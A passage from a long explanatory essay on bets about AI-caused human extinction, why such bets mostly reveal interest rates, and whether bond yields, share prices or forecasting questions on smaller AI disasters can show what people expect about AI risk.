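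By 2020 the pessimist has received ten ounces, and by 2025 has paid all ten back. So the pessimist profits if the end comes before 2025, and the optimist profits if it comes later. Since 2025 is halfway between the two predictions, the person whose date was closer wins. Yudkowsky imagined a market in such contracts, which would show when traders expected the end. It couldn't show whether they expected a disaster or a utopia in which nobody needs gold, but he thought one could simply ask them.

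The economist Robin Hanson replied that bets like this would only reveal interest rates. The optimist gets back two ounces after ten years for every ounce paid, so the contract is a loan at 7.2% a year. People lend and borrow at such rates for many reasons, such as wanting things sooner or doubting that they will ever have to repay. Hanson saw no easy way to tell these two motives apart.

Yudkowsky resisted at first. He wanted public figures who disagreed about AI to bet money on it, even if their heirs had to settle the bet. Later he left a comment telling his past self that Hanson was right and the idea didn't work. In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a simpler version, in which the pessimist gets cash up front and, if wrong, makes a single repayment with interest and a penalty. In the comments on *Betting on bad futures*, a forum post about Jones's idea, Yudkowsky called Hanson's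 objection "a bit knockdown" and wrote that he should have said "Oops". Five years later he accepted a bet of this kind.

### What the two sides have to settle

Anyone who wants to make a prepaid bet needs to agree on four things with the other side:

1. the event, and the date by which it has to happen
2. the sum the optimist pays now
3. the sum the pessimist repays if the event hasn't happened, and how to adjust it for inflation
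4. the security, if any, that the optimist gets for the repayment

Defining the event can take more words than the rest of the bet's terms combined. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) published terms that Yudkowsky had written. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth and an AI outside human control is using up most of what humanity could have had in the universe. Caplan would still lose if the only survivors were in a mine shaft, but he would win if somebody deliberately used an obedient AI to end the world. If everyone still seems to be here in 2030, Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that we might be living in a simulation.

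Inflation matters because these bets run for years. If prices rose by 3% a year for 13 years, $200 would buy what $136 bought at the start. The 2017 terms tie the repayment to the US consumer price index. If the index becomes unusable, the two men have to agree on another or let a third party decide.

Caplan has no security beyond Yudkowsky's word, but the terms cover death from ordinary causes. Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay if they inherit more than $200 from him.

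### Three bets and where they stand

Caplan announced at Econlib in January 2017 that he had sent Yudkowsky the money. Their bet was small, but for seven years it was the best known of its kind. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) then described a bet a hundred times as large. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to AI safety but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause, and he put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Greg Colbourn thought that AI with human-level general abilities was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. Grilo sent the money directly to PauseAI, the campaign that Colbourn supports.

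Colbourn also made the third bet. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn accepted the same terms and deadline as Yudkowsky, but with a larger stake.

| Optimist and pessimist | Paid in advance | Repayment, before inflation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 | Running |
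| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027 | Running, with repayment due in January 2028 |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 | Running |

So none of the three has yet tested whether a pessimist pays up, though a fourth arrangement has come closer. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes it. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch in return for $7,500 from Colbourn, adjusted for inflation, in two instalments. Colbourn owes each instalment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. The first, of $3,125, was due in July 2026, when that condition was met, but bruce's post has no update on whether the money arrived. The second, of $4,375, is due in January 2028.

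### The simple reading

It is tempting to work out a probability of extinction from the terms. Let *A* be the sum the optimist pays now, *B* the repayment in today's money, *T* the number of years between them and *r* the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. If the optimist had kept the money and invested it, it would have grown to *A*(1 + *r*)^*T*. With the bet, they get *B* if humanity survives, which has probability 1 − *p*. The two are equal on average when

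*p* = 1 − *A*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *B*

On this reading, an optimist should accept the bet if they think the risk is lower than *p*, and a pessimist should accept it if they think the risk is higher. The table gives *p* for each bet at three interest rates.

| Bet | Real rate of 0 | Real rate of 2% | Real rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 3 years and 8 months | 50% | 46% | 40% |
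| Caplan and Colbourn, a little under 4 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |

The 2017 bet in the first row is a reason for caution, because it could imply a risk of 50% or 6%, depending on an interest rate that its terms don't specify.

The shorter bets depend less on the interest rate, but there is another reason to doubt that their terms came from anyone's estimate of the risk. In all three, the pessimist pays back exactly double, although Yudkowsky got 13 years to do so and Colbourn got less than four. Colbourn's bet has the same terms and deadline as Yudkowsky's because Caplan offered him the same deal. If the terms reflected how much each man feared AI, they would match only by coincidence. Caplan was pleased, since he now expects to double his money in a third of the time. He adds that people who fear AI should think he is more likely to lose in 2026 than he was in 2017, because AI has advanced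 faster than most people expected.

### Why the risk drops out

The formula counts extinction as a loss for the optimist, but extinction would also make Caplan's $100 worthless if he had kept it in savings. So he only needs to consider the case where humanity survives, and compare the $200 he would get from Yudkowsky in 2030 with what his $100 would otherwise have grown to by then. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level.

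Similarly, if Yudkowsky wants an extra $100 to spend in 2017, he can get it from Caplan or from a bank. Extinction would cancel either debt, and he would have to repay either if humanity survives, so he should take the cheaper one.

The real interest rate built into a prepaid bet is

*s* = (*B* / *A*)^(1/*T*) − 1

This gives 5.5% a year for the 2017 bet and about 20% for each of Colbourn's, including the one with bruce. An optimist with savings gains if *s* is higher than the return they can get elsewhere, and a pessimist gains if *s* is lower than the rate at which they can borrow elsewhere. Neither condition involves *p*, so two people who both consider AI harmless would be happy to bet on Grilo's terms if one had savings in the bank and the other was paying 25% on a credit card.

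By this standard, Yudkowsky's bet was an expensive way to raise $100 if he could have borrowed the money until 2030 at 6%. He would then have owed the bank $213, whereas he will owe Caplan $259 even if inflation is only 2% a year.

The risk does matter to a pessimist who has nowhere else to borrow, because they have to compare the bet with doing nothing. Colbourn was close to this position, since banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, whatever his assets were worth. If he thinks a euro for PauseAI in 2024 does as much good as *k* euros in 2028, he gains from the bet when *k* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability he gives to never having to repay. If *p* is 50%, *k* only has to be above 1.

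But Colbourn also said that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028. If so, he should have taken the bet even if he had been certain he would have to repay. His urgency comes from his fear of AI, so the bet partly reflects his beliefs, but nobody can calculate them from it.

### Making sure the optimist gets paid

Grilo gave more thought to the risk that Colbourn would default than to the risk of extinction. He would otherwise have kept the money in a global index fund, and global shares returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by the time Colbourn has to pay, so Grilo needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average to break even. He expected to receive 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him about his finances.

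The simple reading treats the other 40% as a probability of extinction. For Grilo, it was the share of the repayment he could afford to lose to default. He will miss the money if Colbourn is alive in January 2028 and has spent it all, but not if extinction stops Colbourn from paying.

That is a real danger with a sincere pessimist. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* points out that in Jones's version, Alice believes the world will end next year, so she has every reason to spend all she has by then. Bob knows this, and the more convinced she is, the riskier it is to lend to her, so he shouldn't lend her anything.

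Having the pessimist set the repayment aside at the start would solve this problem, but it would make the bet pointless for them. The table uses the example of a pessimist with €20,000 who is considering Grilo's terms, and it leaves out inflation and any return on savings.

| What the pessimist does | Can spend before the deadline | Has left if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| No bet, spends half | €10,000 | €10,000 |
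| No bet, spends everything | €20,000 | Nothing |
| Bets and locks up the repayment | €10,000 | Nothing |
| Bets and spends everything | €30,000 | A debt of €20,000 |

A pessimist who bets and locks up the repayment is worse off than one who spends half of their savings. Only the last row gives the pessimist extra money to spend, and it leaves the optimist with just a promise of repayment. Yudkowsky made this argument to Colbourn, who answered that he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, since he saw about a 50% chance that humanity would survive the next five years.

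One solution is to rely on the pessimist's future earnings. A reader of Lermen's proposal for bets on policy suggested giving the loser a year after the deadline to find the money. That would be plenty of time for Yudkowsky's $200, but €20,000 is more than many people can save in a year. The stronger the security has to be, the more it helps to pledge something the pessimist can use in the meantime. For example, Alice can pledge her house, live in it until the deadline, and give it to Bob if the world hasn't ended by then.

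Colbourn tried to set up such a bet. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, and he owned a house in Manchester that he let to holidaymakers. Several people offered to bet against him for sums between $1,000 and six figures, and one of them asked for a building as security. But someone who had consulted a lawyer had told Colbourn that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Another commenter thought the law might treat the bet as a home loan, subject to rules on mortgages and excessive interest.

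He found problems with the alternatives too. Escrow, in which a third party both sides trust holds the money until the deadline, would bring back the lock-up problem. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically, would need to hold far more than the sum owed in case the currency crashed. He preferred to offer his reputation as security, saying he valued it more than the stakes, but he accepted that strangers couldn't be expected to take his word for it.

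Colbourn thought donations would avoid some of these problems, and his deals with Grilo and bruce both used them. Grilo found it easier to trust someone who was giving the money to a cause than someone who wanted it for himself. bruce also worded the agreement as two gifts, one of them conditional, hoping a court would be more willing to enforce that than a wager. He shared the template for others to use but warned that it guarantees nothing. A reader who liked the idea said it seemed more like a donation trade than a bet.

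### What Colbourn was buying

A commenter under Grilo's post told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later, even at a high rate of interest. The commenter also suggested a cheaper method for someone with €20,000 of investments, which was to sell everything, spend half, and use the other half as the deposit on a loan to buy €20,000 of investments again.

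Colbourn replied that this second method could ruin him, because a 50% fall in prices would wipe out the deposit. He could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at around 10% a year, and he feared the rate could rise above 15%. That is still less than the 20% he is paying Grilo, before counting inflation. He also expected his investments, including start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by 2028 if humanity survived. If they did, he would make money on the bet, but he would have made more with a cheaper loan.

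Colbourn said his major motivation for accepting the extra cost was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He hoped attention to the bet would persuade at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He also wanted PauseAI to have the money while he thought it could still make a difference. If the commenter's figure of €15,000 is right, Colbourn agreed to pay about €5,000 more than he had to, which he will owe only if humanity survives.

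Colbourn had hoped to bet against an "e/acc" (effective accelerationist), someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible and dismisses the danger, which would have made for better publicity. Grilo, who took the bet, belonged to the same movement of donors as many of the people Colbourn had already convinced. Colbourn had earlier advertised a similar bet on X for almost a year and found one taker, for about $30.

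Some readers thought the exercise was misleading. One considered it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgement about the facts when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes to make up for it in publicity. If people do this often, nobody can learn much from anyone's bets. As a more extreme example, the reader cited the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet in 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, and conceded. The reader credited Colbourn with being unusually open about his motives. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

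The objection is a good reason not to read "double or nothing by 2028" as Colbourn's estimate of the odds. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the bet as a sign that he means what he says, because the bad terms strengthen that sign. If Grilo had offered money at 2% a year, anyone would have taken it, including people who think AI is harmless. Someone who agrees to pay 20% must want the money urgently, want to be seen paying, or have no better lender, and all three were true of Colbourn to some extent.

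### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan ends his post on the 2026 bet by saying that he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks they obviously would be if they took their own view seriously.

How much someone should borrow depends on how worried they are. If everyone might die before a loan falls due, the borrower can expect to repay less. With a real interest rate of *i* and a chance *h* of extinction each year, the expected cost of borrowing for a year is (1 + *i*)(1 − *h*) − 1.

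Hubinger's figure implies a risk of about 1% a year, which lowers the expected cost of a 6% loan to 4.9% a year. That might justify a slightly larger mortgage, but not a lavish final spending spree. For someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction by the end of 2027, as Colbourn roughly did in 2024, the yearly risk is about 17%. Even a 10% loan would then have an expected cost of −9% a year, so they could expect to repay less than they borrowed. Caplan's argument applies to people like that. Colbourn, the one he has met, is borrowing from Caplan, Grilo and bruce, and against his own cryptocurrency, and would have borrowed much more if he had found a way to secure the debt.

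Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, gives other reasons to avoid debt. Someone who borrows until 2033 and intends to repay has to start preparing now, so they don't have much more to spend than before. They also need to be right about the date. Yudkowsky had said that AI with human-level abilities could come very soon and seemed inevitable by 2050. Someone who fully believed this might still have a ten-year loan fall due while everyone was alive, perhaps shortly before the money would have been most useful. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, which are cheap and long. He thinks warning other people or working on the problem full-time takes far less certainty to justify than wrecking one's finances.

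He also doubts that spending more would make people much happier. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, he writes, but not for years. This fits with how little people with a fatal illness change their spending. If a diagnosis doesn't change how people spend, a forecast about AI probably won't either, so their spending is poor evidence of what they believe.

There are exceptions. According to Mowshowitz, RAND Corporation employees who worked on American nuclear strategy during the Cold War were known for not paying into their pensions, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. They passed Caplan's test of sincerity, but the nuclear war they expected didn't happen.

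At the other extreme, a computer science professor told a festival audience that AI had about a 99% chance of killing everyone within ten years or so. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement, and he dodged the question. *You can't really bet on doom*, which retells the story, grants that people with such high estimates should at least have thought about their own plans. But it also describes a drawback that Bloom's question leaves out. Someone who wants to convince a policymaker has to look sensible, and cashing in a pension to spend it before the apocalypse would make that harder.

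The economist Tyler Cowen's challenge to worried people doesn't involve debt. He argues in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that they should buy put options far "out of the money". A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options and keeping everything else invested as usual. He says most of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm, when the options would pay out well before everyone died. Buyers who turn out to be wrong can think of the money as spent on insurance they didn't need.

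Options that pay out in a crash avoid the worst problem with contracts on extinction, because the winner is alive to collect. Whether they are a good bet depends on the chance that a crash comes first, rather than the chance of extinction itself. Suppose a one-year option pays 50 times its cost in a crash, and crashes this deep happen once in a hundred years for ordinary reasons. To break even, the buyer needs AI to add another percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction over ten years has a yearly risk of about 2.2%. If half of the routes to extinction begin with a crash, the options are just about worth buying. If only one in ten does, they lose money on average, even though the buyer's estimate of the extinction risk is the same.

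Many people who fear AI expect few of those crashes. Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously and has a smaller chance of killing everyone. Betting on a fall would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen finds this too simple because it ignores everything in between. He suspects that people who won't buy the options know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad". He doesn't consider that they may expect the market to keep rising until very late.

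Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy. They recommended shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some suggested options that pay if the whole stock market rises steeply. He explains that they believe AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone. Investors can profit if the first is true, so in market terms the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

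Cowen doesn't accept such purchases as evidence of fear, because shares usually earn a normal return even for people who are wrong about AI. He has a point, since an enthusiast with no worries would buy the same shares. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the worried side that its view is so hard to distinguish from optimism about AI.

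## Reading extinction risk from interest rates instead

Nobody can spend the winnings from a contract on extinction, so its price may not reflect what traders believe. But people who fear extinction may change how they save and borrow while they are still alive, which doesn't depend on a payout afterward. Someone who thinks everyone could be dead in five years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If enough people think this way, there is less money to lend and more demand for it, so interest rates rise.

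Hanson objected in 2007 that Yudkowsky's gold bets would only reveal interest rates. But if the rates themselves contain the information about extinction risk, we can skip the bets and look at the bond market, where the sums are far larger than on Manifold.

Interest rates also avoid a problem with NO shares. A trader's estimate of the risk affects whether they should buy NO only if they would otherwise spend the money. For anyone deciding whether to save a dollar, the estimate does matter, because the alternative is to spend it.

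### How extinction risk enters the interest rate

Suppose a lender who sees no risk of extinction wants $102.80 back next year for every $100 lent today. If they come to believe there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive next year, they will want about $108.20, because 95% of $108.20 is $102.80.

The general formula needs four quantities besides the real interest rate *r*:

- *h* is the chance of extinction each year.
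- ρ (rho) is impatience, the yearly rate at which people prefer to have things sooner even if they are sure to survive.
- *g* is the yearly growth in what people consume.
- γ (gamma) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

Saving a dollar and spending it are equally attractive when

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^γ / (1 − *h*)

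For small numbers, this is close to a simple sum:

*r* ≈ ρ + *h* + γ*g*

Without the extinction term, this is the Ramsey rule. It includes growth because people who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save. The table uses an impatience of 1%, growth of 1.8% and a γ of 1.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of extinction within ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
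| 1% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 8.2% |

If everyone agreed with Hubinger that the risk is a little over 1% a year, real interest rates would be about one percentage point higher than if nobody worried. (A higher rate would also raise the price ceiling on extinction contracts.)

### The case that investors don't expect transformative AI soon

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a forum post in early 2023 and expanded it that November into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They assume that if it goes well, the economy will grow by 30% a year, which would put the real interest rate at about 31%, and that if it goes badly, everyone will die. Investors who expect either outcome soon should be reluctant to lend.

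Yet at the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 10 or 30 years at 1.6% a year after inflation. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real interest rate of −2.4%. At that rate, lenders get back about 30% of what they lent, after inflation. People who expected to be dead or extremely rich by then would have been very unlikely to accept those terms.

Chow and colleagues used a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They assumed a 15% chance that its arrival kills everyone and an 85% chance that it brings 30% growth. The 30-year real interest rate in their model was then 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2032, the rate rose by 6.5 points, and with a 50% chance by 2027, it rose by 13. Real rates in their historical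 data had never been above 5%.

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years, and not a high probability on it within 30 to 50 years. The alternative was that investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a lot of money. The researchers thought markets were usually efficient enough to make the first explanation more likely.

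This conclusion is about when transformative AI will arrive and has very little bearing on whether it will kill us. Changing the chance that its arrival is fatal from 0 to 100% raised the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be almost 14 times richer, so with a γ of 1 an extra dollar would be worth a fourteenth of what it is worth now, which would discourage saving almost as much as expecting to be dead by then.

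### Do interest rates really respond to growth and death?

Fairly good evidence links higher expected growth to higher real interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional economists' growth forecasts for 89 countries. Using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, they found that when expected growth was one percentage point higher, the 10-year real rate was about 0.6 points higher. But expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in interest rates over time.

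For death, they had to rely mainly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that a shared danger raises interest rates for a whole economy. The small change in spending among people with a fatal illness suggests that the effect can be weak.

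The Cold War should be the best test, because millions of people feared the same catastrophe at once, but the two versions of the argument describe the evidence differently. According to the post, people who gave nuclear war a higher probability saved less. The paper mostly reports that they saved more, though it includes one comparison between countries that shows the opposite. Either result would make some sense. Fear of extinction would reduce saving, but a nuclear war would leave survivors who might value their savings, so fear of war could increase it.

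### What rates in late 2026 imply

Real interest rates have risen a long way since the post. The yield on 10-year TIPS, which are US government bonds that protect the holder against inflation, rose 1.35 percentage points, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95% in early December (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, Lange, 2026). This yield is the yearly return above inflation to someone who buys now and holds the bond until it matures.

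If we attributed the whole rise to fear of extinction, the formula would give an extra risk of 1.35% a year, or about 13% over ten years, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. If we started instead from the 2.8% that Chow and colleagues' model gives for a world with no transformative AI, only 0.15 points would be left to explain, and the risk would be 1.5% over ten years. In 2022, the same subtraction would have given a negative risk of extinction, so the model's starting level is not reliable enough for this calculation. The rise could also reflect hopes of faster growth, or have nothing to do with AI's effects on anyone's future.

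The rise in interest rates has plenty of ordinary explanations. Baker's *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High* (2026) lists larger US budget deficits after the war on Iran, the trillions of dollars that technology companies plan to spend on data centres, and President Trump's unpredictability. In August, Reuters reported that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade as governments and AI companies sold more bonds (Robertson, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three estimates in which higher expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase in Treasury yields.

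Data centres make it harder to infer extinction risk from interest rates, because they connect rates to AI in another way. A company that borrows to build one expects to have customers for years, and its borrowing pushes up rates even if no lender has thought about extinction. So AI may well be part of the reason rates have risen, but through optimism about profits.

The conclusion about short timelines still holds under its own assumptions. According to the formula, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and the rate has not risen by nearly that much. Either most investors still don't expect such AI soon, or their expectations don't affect interest rates the way the formula assumes.

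### What happened to bond yields when new AI models came out

Looking at changes over a few weeks avoids some of these problems, because deficits and wars don't usually arrive on the same day as a new AI model. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared US bond yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after. Then they did the same for 5,000 random sets of dates, to see how often a change that large would occur by chance.

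Yields on long-term government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. For bonds of 10 to 30 years, a change that extreme occurred around the random dates only 2% to 3% of the time. The fall began about seven trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access, and lasted at least three weeks. In a narrower window of five days on each side, the result was not statistically significant.

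After the releases, yields moved about as much as usual and tended to fall. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger moves, up after some releases and down after others, which is what should happen if releases tell investors a lot about AI.

If new models had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. The fall has three possible explanations in the paper's model, and it could be a mixture of them:

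- Investors came to expect slower economic growth.
- They came to think extinction less likely.
- They came to think "bliss" less likely, meaning growth so fast that nobody lacks anything.

Bond yields can't distinguish extinction from bliss, even in principle, because money stops mattering after either. Greater uncertainty about growth could also have lowered yields, but it should have lowered them more for longer bonds, and the drop was about the same across maturities.

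If investors' views on growth hadn't changed, each release would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, compared with an average day. Over 15 releases, that adds up to almost two points. For this to be the full explanation, investors would have needed to start with an estimate of at least 2%, or to have raised it again between releases. It seems more plausible that the new models led some investors to expect less growth from AI.

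There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, and the six-week windows around them overlap, so one unrelated drop in yields could count three times. The results were similar for the median release, and yields didn't behave the same way around central bank meetings or inflation reports, which is some evidence that AI was the cause. Andrews and Farboodi also report similar falls for corporate and inflation-protected bonds, but the paper prints the same significance figures for both, which looks like a copying mistake.

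The effect is also small compared with the usual movements in yields. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November 2026. That is more than twice the average change around a release, so we can learn almost nothing from the bond market's reaction to any single AI model.

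### Why fear might not reach bond prices

If investors underestimate the danger, someone who understands it should be able to profit by trading against them. Chow and colleagues suggest betting that interest rates will rise, for example by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. If long-term real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of 20-year inflation-linked bonds would lose roughly 60% of its value, and the trader would keep most of that as profit. Chow and colleagues estimate that at least $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone.

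This works only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If they never do, a trader who is right about extinction will keep paying interest on the borrowed bonds until everyone dies. Someone who buys a YES share on extinction hoping to sell it early has the same problem. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet fails in this way only if AI takes over very suddenly and investors are very slow to see it coming. But many people who fear extinction expect a sudden takeover, so they have little reason to make the bet.

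A winning bet wouldn't prove much either. Someone whose fear of AI led them to bet on higher real rates in early 2023 would probably be ahead by now, but they would have made the same money if a war or a budget deficit had pushed rates up.

Borrowing avoids the timing problem, because the borrower has the money straight away. But the lender has to agree, and banks wouldn't lend to Colbourn. People who can't borrow can only stop saving, and once their savings reach zero, becoming more afraid has no further effect on the interest rate.

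Others could borrow but don't want to, either for the reasons Mowshowitz gives or because they plan for being wrong, so their fear doesn't affect the bond market.

The remaining pessimists may not have enough money to move interest rates noticeably. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Suppose people who own 1% of all wealth see a 5% chance of extinction each year and everyone else sees none. The average is 0.05%, which would raise interest rates by 0.05 percentage points, too little to detect in a market that can move almost six times as far in ten days. Even if the pessimists owned 10% of all wealth, rates would rise by only half a percentage point, less than real rates have risen since 2022.

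So a low interest rate is decent evidence that most wealthy investors don't expect extinction soon. It is much weaker evidence that people who have studied the question don't expect it, because a pension fund manager who has never considered AI risk still influences bond prices in proportion to the size of the fund.

### Saving more because AI is coming

The formula assumes that people who expect AI to transform the economy will save less, but they might save more if they think wealth will matter more afterwards. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a case in which AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and households that own more capital on that day get a larger share of the AI workers. Each household therefore saves more beforehand to get ahead of the others. Because they all do this, none gets ahead, and they all give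 up consumption without gaining a larger share.

In the model, so much saving lowers the return on capital such as factories, but the interest rate on loans rises. A household can't count money it lends towards its share of the AI workers, so it wants to be paid extra for lending. One-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who gets the AI workers. Nobody in this model fears extinction, yet its interest rates are as high as they would be if people saw a yearly extinction risk of roughly 7% to 12%.

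Maresca has since produced a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that gives the opposite result (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In the main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. In models like these, people facing an uncertain future will often accept a very low return on safe assets.

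Faster growth may not discourage saving, as the formula assumes it does. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI creates wonderful new things to buy, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become. Someone replying in the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the argument but not that it refutes it, because most investors who expect AI to make them much richer probably also expect to need each extra dollar less.

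The next table puts these possibilities side by side.

| What investors come to expect | Likely effect on real interest rates |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Up |
| Very fast growth that makes nearly everyone richer | Up |
| Very fast growth, mostly in new things worth saving for | Little change |
| A world in which today's wealth decides who controls AI workers | Up |
| Fast growth with large risks to people's own incomes | Down |
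| A catastrophe that most people survive | Often down, as people save for emergencies |

Interest rates can therefore stay the same while investors become much more worried about extinction, as long as they also become more worried about their jobs. If AI left an extra dollar as valuable as before, a rise in rates would be easier to attribute to extinction, since growth would no longer be a competing explanation. But we would still have to rule out budget deficits, central banks and the race for wealth.

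### Whether AI shares can insure against AI

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines whether shares in AI companies could insure people against losing their income to AI. Chen wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents generated most of the rest. Chen admits in the preface that one of the main results, on whether people would want to block AI development, is incorrect as stated.

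In the model, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and total dividends grow by half. Each dollar of AI dividends therefore becomes $3.20, compared with $1.20 for other companies. Because AI shares pay best when households have lost income, investors will pay more for them. With a 1% yearly chance of such an advance, AI shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

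The insurance is only partial, because founders and early investors hold much of the equity that would gain the most, and ordinary households can't buy it. It is also expensive. Suppose a worker earning $50,000 a year wants to replace the quarter of their pay, $12,500, that they would lose. On the paper's numbers, they would need AI shares that currently pay about $5,700 a year in dividends. If such shares cost 50 times their yearly dividends, the worker would need roughly $284,000, which few people with that salary have to invest.

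The shares might not pay out even if AI succeeds. Chow and colleagues point out that a government could take over the winning company, or that the company might not be publicly traded. Faster growth could also raise interest rates so much that share prices fall despite higher profits.

AI shares can't insure investors against extinction, which would make them as worthless as a winning YES share. In Chen's model, a higher risk of extinction makes AI shares cheaper relative to other shares, because it leaves fewer futures in which they pay off as insurance against job loss. But they would also become relatively cheaper if investors decided that AI was less likely to take their jobs, so a fall in their relative price could mean that investors are either more or less afraid of AI.

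## Choosing questions that survivors can settle

We can't learn much about the risk of extinction from interest rates or share prices, because too many other things move them. We can instead ask about the risk directly and change the question or the payment so that someone is alive to collect, but every way of doing this has a drawback.

### Smaller disasters

If AI kills a thousand people in an accident, almost everyone who bet on it will be alive to collect. Forecasters can also build up a track record on accidents, because some of them will happen. Harford mentions this advantage of asking about smaller losses of money or life, which might tell us something about larger risks.

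The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. Each week, four leading AI models do their own web research, and each gives a probability and a short justification (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). AIRO publishes the median forecast. The questions cover events ranging from the loss of about a thousand lives to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

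The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' forecasts for the largest catastrophe with human experts' forecasts on a similar question.

| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by | AIRO, September 2026 | Human experts, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models also disagree with each other. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. None of them has money locked up, but they can read market prices and expert surveys online and may repeat any biases in them.

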